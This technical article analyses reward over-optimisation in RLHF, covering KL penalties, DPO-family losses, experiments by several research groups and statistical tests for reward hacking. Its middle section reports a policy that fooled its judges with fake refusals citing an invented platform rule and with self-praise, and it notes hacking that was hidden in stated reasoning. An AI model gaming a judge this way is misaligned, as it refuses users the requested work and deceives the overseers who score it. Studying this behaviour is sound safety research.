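Gao and colleagues varied the KL weight using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At higher weights, the KL divergence levelled off during training. But as far as they could measure, the penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL, so a penalised run followed the same curve of gold score against KL as an unpenalised one and stopped partway along it.

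At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised ones but the same gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

Unpenalised training may make some changes that increase KL without affecting the proxy score. The penalty discourages those changes, so more of the KL comes from changes that raise the score. In the Gaussian example, a higher proxy score at the same KL would also have meant a higher true reward. It didn't here, which suggests that the extra proxy score came mostly from errors in the proxy.

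Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

A KL penalty can be worth having even when it is equivalent to early stopping and doesn't improve the curve of true reward against KL. Suppose two runs have the same length, but the penalty makes one level off at twice the KL that gives the highest true reward, while the other reaches ten times that KL. By the fitted curve, the first keeps 92% of the best gain and the second ends up worse than the reference policy. However, choosing β takes the same knowledge of the true reward as choosing when to stop.

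New labels could improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues consider having people relabel the policy's responses and training a new proxy k times, at equal intervals of d. If a and b stayed the same in every round and the distances added up, the final gain would rise by b·d·log k, and the peak would be k times as high and k times as far from the reference. They didn't test this, and the prediction must fail for large k, but no KL weight in their sweep raised the peak.

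### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the tilted policy in reverse. Since r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, a policy implies a reward for every response, and log Z cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. The implied difference in reward between the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l is

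$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

DPO adjusts the policy to reduce log(1 + e^{−m}), which is the usual loss for a reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these algorithms over-optimise too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO's loss, IPO's squared loss (m − 1)², and SLiC's hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

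The win rate rose with KL and then fell, much as the gold score had. With small values of β, most models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, and then their win rate dropped while the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model reached the highest KL divergence at a given β and got worse almost immediately. Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends for Gemma 2 2B and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

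The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their PPO runs also described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so these data don't favour their formula in particular.

The choice of loss affected how well β controlled the policy. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference between the two responses' log-ratios grows, so if labellers always prefer one response to the other, training can increase that difference indefinitely at any β. IPO's loss is lowest when the difference is 1/β, and training reduces the difference if it gets larger. SLiC's hinge loss is flat beyond 1/β, so it stops increasing the difference but doesn't reduce it. In the experiments, SLiC behaved much like DPO, while IPO generally stayed at lower KL for the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

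Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the variation in log(π/π_ref) in smaller models and in models with a smaller KL budget. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. This fits the earlier calculation that doubling the average response length can take as little as 0.33 nats. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and over-optimisation may have got worse.

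The training statistics were also not a reliable basis for choosing β. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implied reward predicted people's preferences had no clear relationship with the win rate.

In these experiments, people labelled the training data but GPT-4 judged the summaries, so some of the measured difference may come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labellers'. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same model to label the data and measure the result.

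### A weight that worked in most runs

The best result for a KL penalty comes from the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and preferences. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as a substitute for the true reward. They trained five policies at each penalty weight, with different random seeds. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty.

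| Training | True reward | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Training without a penalty lost 7.21 points of true reward, and training with the best KL weight gained 0.44. So by the median, a finite KL weight removed net harm and allowed some improvement.

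But Laidlaw and colleagues chose that weight using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. Luck also raises the reported score a little, because they used the same five runs to choose the weight and to measure its score. The result shows that a good weight existed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found it using the proxy.

The median also hides a run in which the policy hacked the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers from the trained policies with answers from the reference policy. With the best KL weight, 0.025, the median win rate was 51.5%, but the five seeds ranged from 11.9%, for the policy that hacked the reward, to 53.8%. With the best chi-squared weight, all five were between 52.0% and 54.0%. The two penalties differ by only 0.13 in median true reward, so the better argument for chi-squared here is its consistency.

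The judges' ratings of the hacked run seem to conflict. On the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the five seeds had a median score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored below about 16.1, which is only slightly worse than the reference. Yet if both measurements describe the same runs, GPT-4o-mini preferred one of those policies to the reference only 12% of the time. Either GPT-4o-mini rated the policy too harshly, or the policy had found answers that the larger reward model overrated too. The second explanation is plausible because Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies could hack the larger model with enough optimisation. For that reason, they didn't train a policy on it to serve as an upper limit, so the shortfall from such a limit is unknown in this experiment.

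A KL penalty on actions also worked reasonably well in some of the other environments. In the traffic simulator, the best weight gave a true reward of −1.33 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the reference policy and −57.38 thousand without a penalty. In a simulated pandemic, where the policy sets the level of lockdown, the best weight prevented the drop in true reward but barely improved on the reference policy. The true reward was −12.20, compared with −12.26 for the reference policy, −29.57 without a penalty and −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward.

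### Weights from 0 to 0.1 against a newer judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge design with newer models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. These judges then provided the reward for training policies with GRPO.

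Without a KL penalty, every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually hacked it. The training judge's score climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score fell later and usually peaked higher, but it still fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues then tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, and found similar hacking at all four. Policies trained with weights above 0.01 could still score highly with the training judge, so the penalty hadn't stopped them from optimising the proxy.

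The UK AI Security Institute also found in June 2026 that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack the reward, and that the hacking was less visible in their stated reasoning.

### When the policy fools the gold judge too

Changing the kind of judge had a much larger effect than changing the KL weight. Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. Policies trained against these judges scored high with both the training judge and the gold judge, so the scores alone showed little overstatement.

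The policies had learned to deceive both judges. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama-based policy produced a refusal, claiming that a platform rule forbade writing text. The output then included an end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge scored it 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

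The judge already had instructions to treat any output crafted to earn a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still missed it. The policy also did well on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model.

The earlier tests of the judges did not predict this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, but the policies trained with it received low scores from the gold judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, and the policy trained with it received high scores from the gold judge that it did not deserve.

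The runs with reasoning judges didn't use a KL penalty, so they don't show whether a larger weight would have prevented the fake refusals. These refusals look nothing like the reference policy's normal answers, so their first few lines probably require a large divergence. But once the policy has established a repetitive pattern, continuing it can add little further divergence, as with the silent teacher.

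This is a serious problem for any sweep that relies on one gold judge, because if the policy exploits an error that the proxy and the gold judge share, the measured overstatement can be near zero while the real one is large. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Here, an 8-billion-parameter model manipulated a judge many times its size.

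### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Policy | Proxy | Judge | Effect of the KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.2B | Reward model, 1.2B | Reward model, 6B | Stops the policy earlier on the same curve |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Implied by the policy | GPT-4 | Sets how far the policy moves, and the win rate rises and then falls |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4B | Reward model, 70M | Reward model, 8B | Best weight gives a small gain, but one run in five hacks |
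| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3 judge, 14B | gpt-oss-120b | Similar hacking from 0 to 0.1 |

The range of weights tested probably explains much of the result. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of responses, and Liu and colleagues used groups of eight per prompt. As a rough guide, suppose a hack scores one standard deviation higher than other responses and that deviation stays fixed. At β = 0.1, the largest weight in the sweep, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the hack by e^{10}, or about 22,000. A hack that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 responses would then make up 69% of the trained policy's responses. The smaller weights would hardly restrain the policy at all.

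The actual penalty may be even weaker. As the policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, the standard deviation of their scores shrinks, and GRPO scales up the remaining differences. A constant β therefore penalizes the policy less and less relative to the original scores. So the sweep is good evidence that weights up to 0.1 don't prevent hacking in this setup, but it doesn't show that a weight of 1 would fail. A weight of 1 might also prevent most of the improvement, since even 0.3 cut accuracy considerably in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

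A sweep of penalty weights can easily miss the useful range. In the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues tried chi-squared penalties on actions, starting at a weight of 0.000002. The true reward was below −50 thousand at each of the five smallest weights, which went up to 0.00004. At the next weight, 0.0001, it was −1.29 thousand, better than the reference policy. Someone who had stopped at 0.00004 would have concluded that the penalty made no real difference.

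The way a program applies the penalty may matter as much as its weight. Gao and colleagues used the correct form described earlier, subtracting the penalty from the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead added this term to the training loss, averaged over sampled responses:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right),$$

where λ is the penalty weight. The expression in brackets averages to KL(π‖π_ref), but its gradient doesn't average to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). The logarithm contributes nothing, as in the faulty setup that Shah and colleagues described, and π_ref/π contributes the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

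The two KL directions give very different values when a rare hack becomes common. If a hack goes from one response in a billion to half of all responses, KL(π‖π_ref) is 9.7 nats but KL(π_ref‖π) is only 0.69, because the reference policy almost never produces the hack. This might help explain why one of the five runs failed at the best KL weight. GRPO usually puts the same estimate into its loss, so the sweep by Liu and colleagues may have the same problem. If so, we can learn little about the standard KL penalty from either experiment, and the runs by Gao and colleagues are the cleanest test of it.

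Even a very small KL weight can look safe in a short run and worse in a longer one, because a policy takes time to approach the optimum for its β. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then climbed sharply. An experiment that ended at step 600 would have missed most of that rise, and perhaps the trick that produced it.

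How much RLHF can improve a model depends on the strength of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues started from a small model trained only on demonstrations, while Liu and colleagues started from one that Meta had already post-trained extensively. If most of the reference policy's answers are already good, there are fewer real differences in quality for a noisy proxy to detect, and the true reward may peak closer to the reference. A KL weight that works for a weak reference policy could then be too small for a strong one.

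Finally, the experiments differ in how they compare policies. Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty at equal KL, and Liu and colleagues describe their own finding as consistent with that. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, higher weights did make the KL level off, so at equal training time the penalised policies had moved less from the initial policy. Liu and colleagues compared scores over training time and saw similar hacking at every weight, which suggests that their weights barely slowed this movement. Plotting their gold scores against KL would show whether the penalty also changed the score reached at a given KL.

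## What evidence would show that the gap was removed and not merely limited

A good result at some KL weight could mean that the weight removed the gap, or only that the policy hadn't moved far enough for the gap to show. The two explanations predict different results, but one score from one run isn't enough to distinguish them.

### Three rival predictions

If some finite β removes the gap, then at that weight the true reward should be above the reference policy's, no kind of hack should be more common than under the reference policy, and the shortfall should be indistinguishable from zero. These results should also hold with a different judge.

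If the weight only limits the gap, hacks and gains shrink together as β rises, and both vanish only at the reference policy.

If the KL weight doesn't even limit the gap, the proxy's overstatement stays well above zero as the KL divergence approaches zero, as it can with heavy-tailed errors. One large overstatement at a small KL doesn't establish this, because a limit can exist and still be too loose to be much use. For example, a flaw can go from 30% to 60% of responses at a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats. Measuring the overstatement at several small KL values would show whether it approaches zero.

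A claim that the gap was removed also requires a minimum gain, because any shortfall is too small to measure when the KL is small enough. In the Gaussian example, the shortfall is 10.6% of the possible gain at every KL budget. At 2 nats the shortfall is 0.21, and auditing about 170 responses from each of the two policies gives a 95% margin of error of that size. At 0.02 nats the shortfall is 0.021, and a margin that small takes about 17,000 responses from each. Researchers should therefore report the shortfall as a fraction of what a perfect reward would have gained at the same KL.

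Four tests could help to separate removal from limitation.

| Test | Varied | Held fixed | If the weight removes the gap | If it only limits the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of β | β, including 0 | Proxy, reference policy, KL at which runs are compared | Some β gains as much true reward as a perfect reward would | Every β gains less than a perfect reward would |
| Planted hack | β and the hack's proxy score | The hack's reference probability | The hack is no more common than in the reference | The hack's rate follows the tilted policy |
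| Better reward model | Proxy | KL, reference policy, judge | True reward stays the same | True reward rises |
| Swapped truth labels | Which accepted responses count as correct | Proxy, β, random seeds | The gap is gone under both labellings | The gap is gone under one labelling at most |

### Sweeping the weight at equal KL

Gao and colleagues ran most of this test. At equal KL, their penalised policies had no measurable advantage in gold score over unpenalised ones. This suggests that the KL weight only stops the policy earlier. The result doesn't measure the shortfall, which would require training a policy on the gold score itself and comparing it with the others at the same KL.

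An easier way to prove that a shortfall exists is to find any policy with a higher true reward and no more KL than the penalised policy, however researchers obtained it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that discouraging large gradients led to a higher win rate, with GPT as the judge, than a KL penalty did. If the winning policy used no more KL, the penalised policy had a shortfall.

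The sweep should include β = 0, because if a positive weight removed the gap, setting β to zero should bring it back. If the gap doesn't return, the proxy may have been good on those prompts, or the training may have suppressed the hacks for another reason, as it did in one of the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues. Someone who had looked only at a run with a tiny positive weight could have credited the penalty with that improvement.

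### A planted hack

A planted hack is a response that researchers teach the reference policy to give at a known rate and that the proxy overrates by a known amount. A program can recognise it, so researchers can count it without a judge.

Suppose the reference policy produces the hack in 0.1% of its responses, and the hack scores 1 point more than every other response. The tilted policy produces it 0.27% of the time at β = 1, 0.73% at β = 0.5, 12.9% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. If a weight removed the gap, the rate would be at most 0.1%. The difference is measurable even at β = 1, where 10,000 samples would contain about 27 hacks instead of 10.

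Real responses have many different scores, so the exact prediction also depends on the normalising constant Z. Planting a second, harmless response avoids that problem, because Z cancels from the odds between the two. If they have equal scores, training shouldn't change their odds, and any change shows how far the trained policy is from the tilted policy.

Li and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They replaced 3% of the target for the model's initial training with wrong strings that the verifier accepts. The correct answer and the wrong string earn the same reward, so the tilted policy keeps their proportions on each problem, which they confirmed numerically to within rounding error. Actual training changed those proportions. With GRPO and groups of eight samples, the wrong strings' share of accepted answers fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own string and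 rose by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. With plain gradient steps and a shared string, wrong strings ended at 100% of accepted answers and accuracy ended at zero.

Researchers have to count hacks separately for each prompt, because pooling the answers to all 64 problems would have made the share of hacks appear to rise by 5.7 points even under the exact tilted policy.

The prediction describes where training ends, and a run can stop long before that. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One loophole let the model earn full reward by writing its own, weaker test function instead of solving the problem. They defined the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited a loophole. A model that did this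 more often at the start didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. With the same starting model, the onset shifted with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt, none of which appear in the formula for the tilted policy.

A run that ends before the onset of hacking can look like a removed gap. One run per KL weight is also weak evidence about what the weight did, because the onset is hard to predict even from runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11.3%. They plan to release their dataset, which includes several strengths of KL penalty, so other researchers could compare hack rates across weights without new training.

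### A better reward model at the same KL

If a KL weight has removed the gap, a more accurate proxy can't raise the true reward at the same KL, so any rise would show that the original weight had left a gap.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues come close to this test. In best-of-n sampling, n determines the KL, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. They compared gold scores at that point for reward models of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Models with lower error on held-out comparisons tended to produce higher gold scores, and there was weak evidence that this error predicts the gold score regardless of model size and amount of data. Four passes through the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged compared with one pass, but one pass through four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

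So at a KL of about 6 nats, the gap was only limited. These policies were trained without a KL penalty, but in the sweep above, a penalty made no measurable difference at equal KL.

A null result would be weaker evidence, because two reward models with the same error can lead to equally bad policies. The better model therefore has to be better on the hacks in question. The KL also has to be large enough for a difference to show. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their PPO runs predicts nearly the same gain at 1 nat for reward models of all sizes, and the predictions diverge only at higher KL.

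### Swapping the truth labels

The last test changes only the definition of a correct response and keeps the proxy and the training the same. Moya and colleagues ran this test in a simulation with a simple policy. The verifier's reward was identical under both definitions, but the correctness curves differed.

Their proofs imply that no KL weight can pass the test under both labellings, so repeating it with a large language model would add little.

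The swap is more useful as a check on the experimental procedure. Swapping the labels should change nothing before the final evaluation. If it changes the chosen β or the step at which training stops, then information about the true reward influenced that choice. The good result that Laidlaw and colleagues got from their best β may therefore be due partly to the penalty and partly to the labels used for tuning.

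### Why ordinary results mislead

A rising proxy reward fits all three predictions. In another simulation by Moya and colleagues, the verifier's reward rose in every run, but the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. Correctness rose at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

Win rates have the same weakness if the proxy is the judge. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n beats the reference policy with probability n/(n+1) by the proxy's own scores, or 94% for n = 16, and that this can happen even as the policy falls further and further short in true reward. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed with variance σ_r², the average error of the response that ordinary best-of-n selects grows without limit as n grows. With the privacy-preserving version the paper proposes, the average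 error approaches σ_r²/σ, where σ is a parameter of the method. This version therefore limits the gap, and the limit has the same form as the 0.25/β in the Gaussian example.

An average true reward can hide rare hacks. Suppose 0.5% of responses become hacks, and each hack lowers its true reward by 5 points. A service that answers a million questions a day would give 5,000 hacked answers. The average would fall by only 0.025, and an average gain of 0.03 on the other responses would more than offset that. With 1,000 judged responses and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.06, so neither change would be visible.

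Averages over training runs can also mislead. When the same wrong string was accepted for all 64 multiplication problems, the ten runs by Li and colleagues ended with hack shares between 2% and 56%. The starting model's share was 12.8%. The mean after training was 16% and the median was 11%, so training appears to have amplified the hacks if judged by the mean but suppressed them if judged by the median.

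A high gold score doesn't prove that the gap is gone, because the policy may have learned to fool the judge. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues found fake refusals that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The second judge should therefore be of a different kind from the first. For example, if the first is a language model, the second could be people who check the answer against the request.

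### How many audits it takes

Suppose auditors check n independent responses from the trained policy and find no hacks. If the true hack rate is h, the probability of this is (1 − h)^n. Setting it to 5% and solving for h gives the 95% upper limit:

$$h \;=\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no hacks in 300 audits bounds the hack rate at 1%, and finding none in 3,000 bounds it at 0.1%. No number of clean audits brings the bound to zero, so sampling cannot show that there are no hacks.

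The removal prediction is even harder to support because it compares the trained policy with the reference. Suppose auditors find no hacks in 3,000 responses from each policy. A hack could still have risen from one in a billion responses under the reference to one in a thousand under the trained policy, a millionfold increase that requires only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. The prediction also covers every kind of hack, and the overall rate can stay flat while one kind becomes more common and another becomes rarer.

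The rule also holds only if auditors recognise every hack they see. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Researchers can estimate the fraction caught by mixing known hacks into the audits, though unfamiliar hacks may be harder to catch.

Choosing β based on audit results weakens the guarantee further. If ten weights each produce a policy with a true hack rate of 1%, each policy has about a 5% chance of showing no hacks in 300 audited responses. The chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 40%. The chosen policy therefore has to be audited again on fresh responses before the 3/n rule is applied.

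### Checking the proxy with reference samples

Developers might prefer to check the proxy before training, by auditing responses from the reference policy and reweighting them. This kind of reweighting, which also served in the search for the best β, is called *importance sampling*. To estimate the average of some quantity f under the trained policy π from n reference samples y₁, …, yₙ, compute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)}.$$

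The estimate is right on average, but with too few samples it can be badly wrong. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that the number needed is roughly e^K, where K is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. Here K is KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence that RLHF penalises. About 7 samples per prompt are needed at 2 nats, 400 at 6 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. By this rule, the 8,192 responses per prompt that Aouad and colleagues reweighted would be enough up to about 9 nats.

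The rule is accurate when log(π/π_ref), over responses from the trained policy, stays close to its average K. If it typically varies by s, roughly e^(K+s) samples are enough and roughly e^(K−s) are too few. In the Gaussian example, s is the standard deviation √(2K), or about 4.5 at 10 nats. That gives a range from about 250 to about 2 million samples, so 22,000 is only a rough guide.

For rare hacks, e^K can greatly underestimate the number of reference samples needed. If training raises a hack's frequency from one response in a billion to 1%, the divergence is 0.15 nats and e^K is about 1.2, but two reference samples are very unlikely to contain the hack. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which replaces K with the divergence between the trained policy restricted to hacks and the reference policy. If both policies produce the same mix of hacks, this divergence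 is log(10⁹), so a billion samples are needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a gap in this approach with a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

Developers may not be able to tell from the samples that they have too few. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled values. They also analyse the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights, which developers need when they don't know Z. With too few samples, this estimate can put nearly all of the trained policy's probability on responses that the policy hardly ever gives.

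Auditing responses from the trained policy itself avoids the e^K requirement, and the 3/n rule applies at any KL. But those audits cover only that policy, so developers need new ones if they lower β or continue training.

### What a proof of removal would have to assume

Sampling can't show that a gap is zero, so showing that the gap was removed requires a proof, which needs assumptions about the proxy error. How strong those assumptions must be depends on what the proof is meant to cover.

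A positive KL budget guarantees zero overstatement for *every* policy within it only if all responses to a given prompt have the same error, in which case there was no gap to remove. If two responses have different errors, moving a little probability from the one with the lower error to the one with the higher error produces a positive overstatement, and a small enough move fits within any budget. If we assume only that errors lie between −c and c, we can limit the overstatement to 2c but can't guarantee that it is zero.

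For the tilted policy alone, calibration removes the overstatement, but the shortfall is zero only if the proxy equals a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant that can differ between prompts. With a single β, the multiple must be the same for all prompts. Otherwise the policy uses too much of its KL budget on prompts where the proxy exaggerates differences in quality.

The requirement that no hack becomes more common has an exact form as well. The tilted policy raises the probability of a response whenever its proxy reward is above

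$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

A proof would have to assume that every hack scores at or below this threshold. As β increases, the threshold falls from near the highest score toward the reference policy's average score, so a stronger penalty makes the assumption harder to satisfy. In the first example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the threshold is 1.44 at β = 0.25 and 0.77 at β = 1. If the response that scores 1 is a hack, it is rarer than in the reference at β = 0.25 (5% against 30%) but more common at β = 1 (38%). If the response that scores 2 is the hack, it is more common than in the reference at every finite β.
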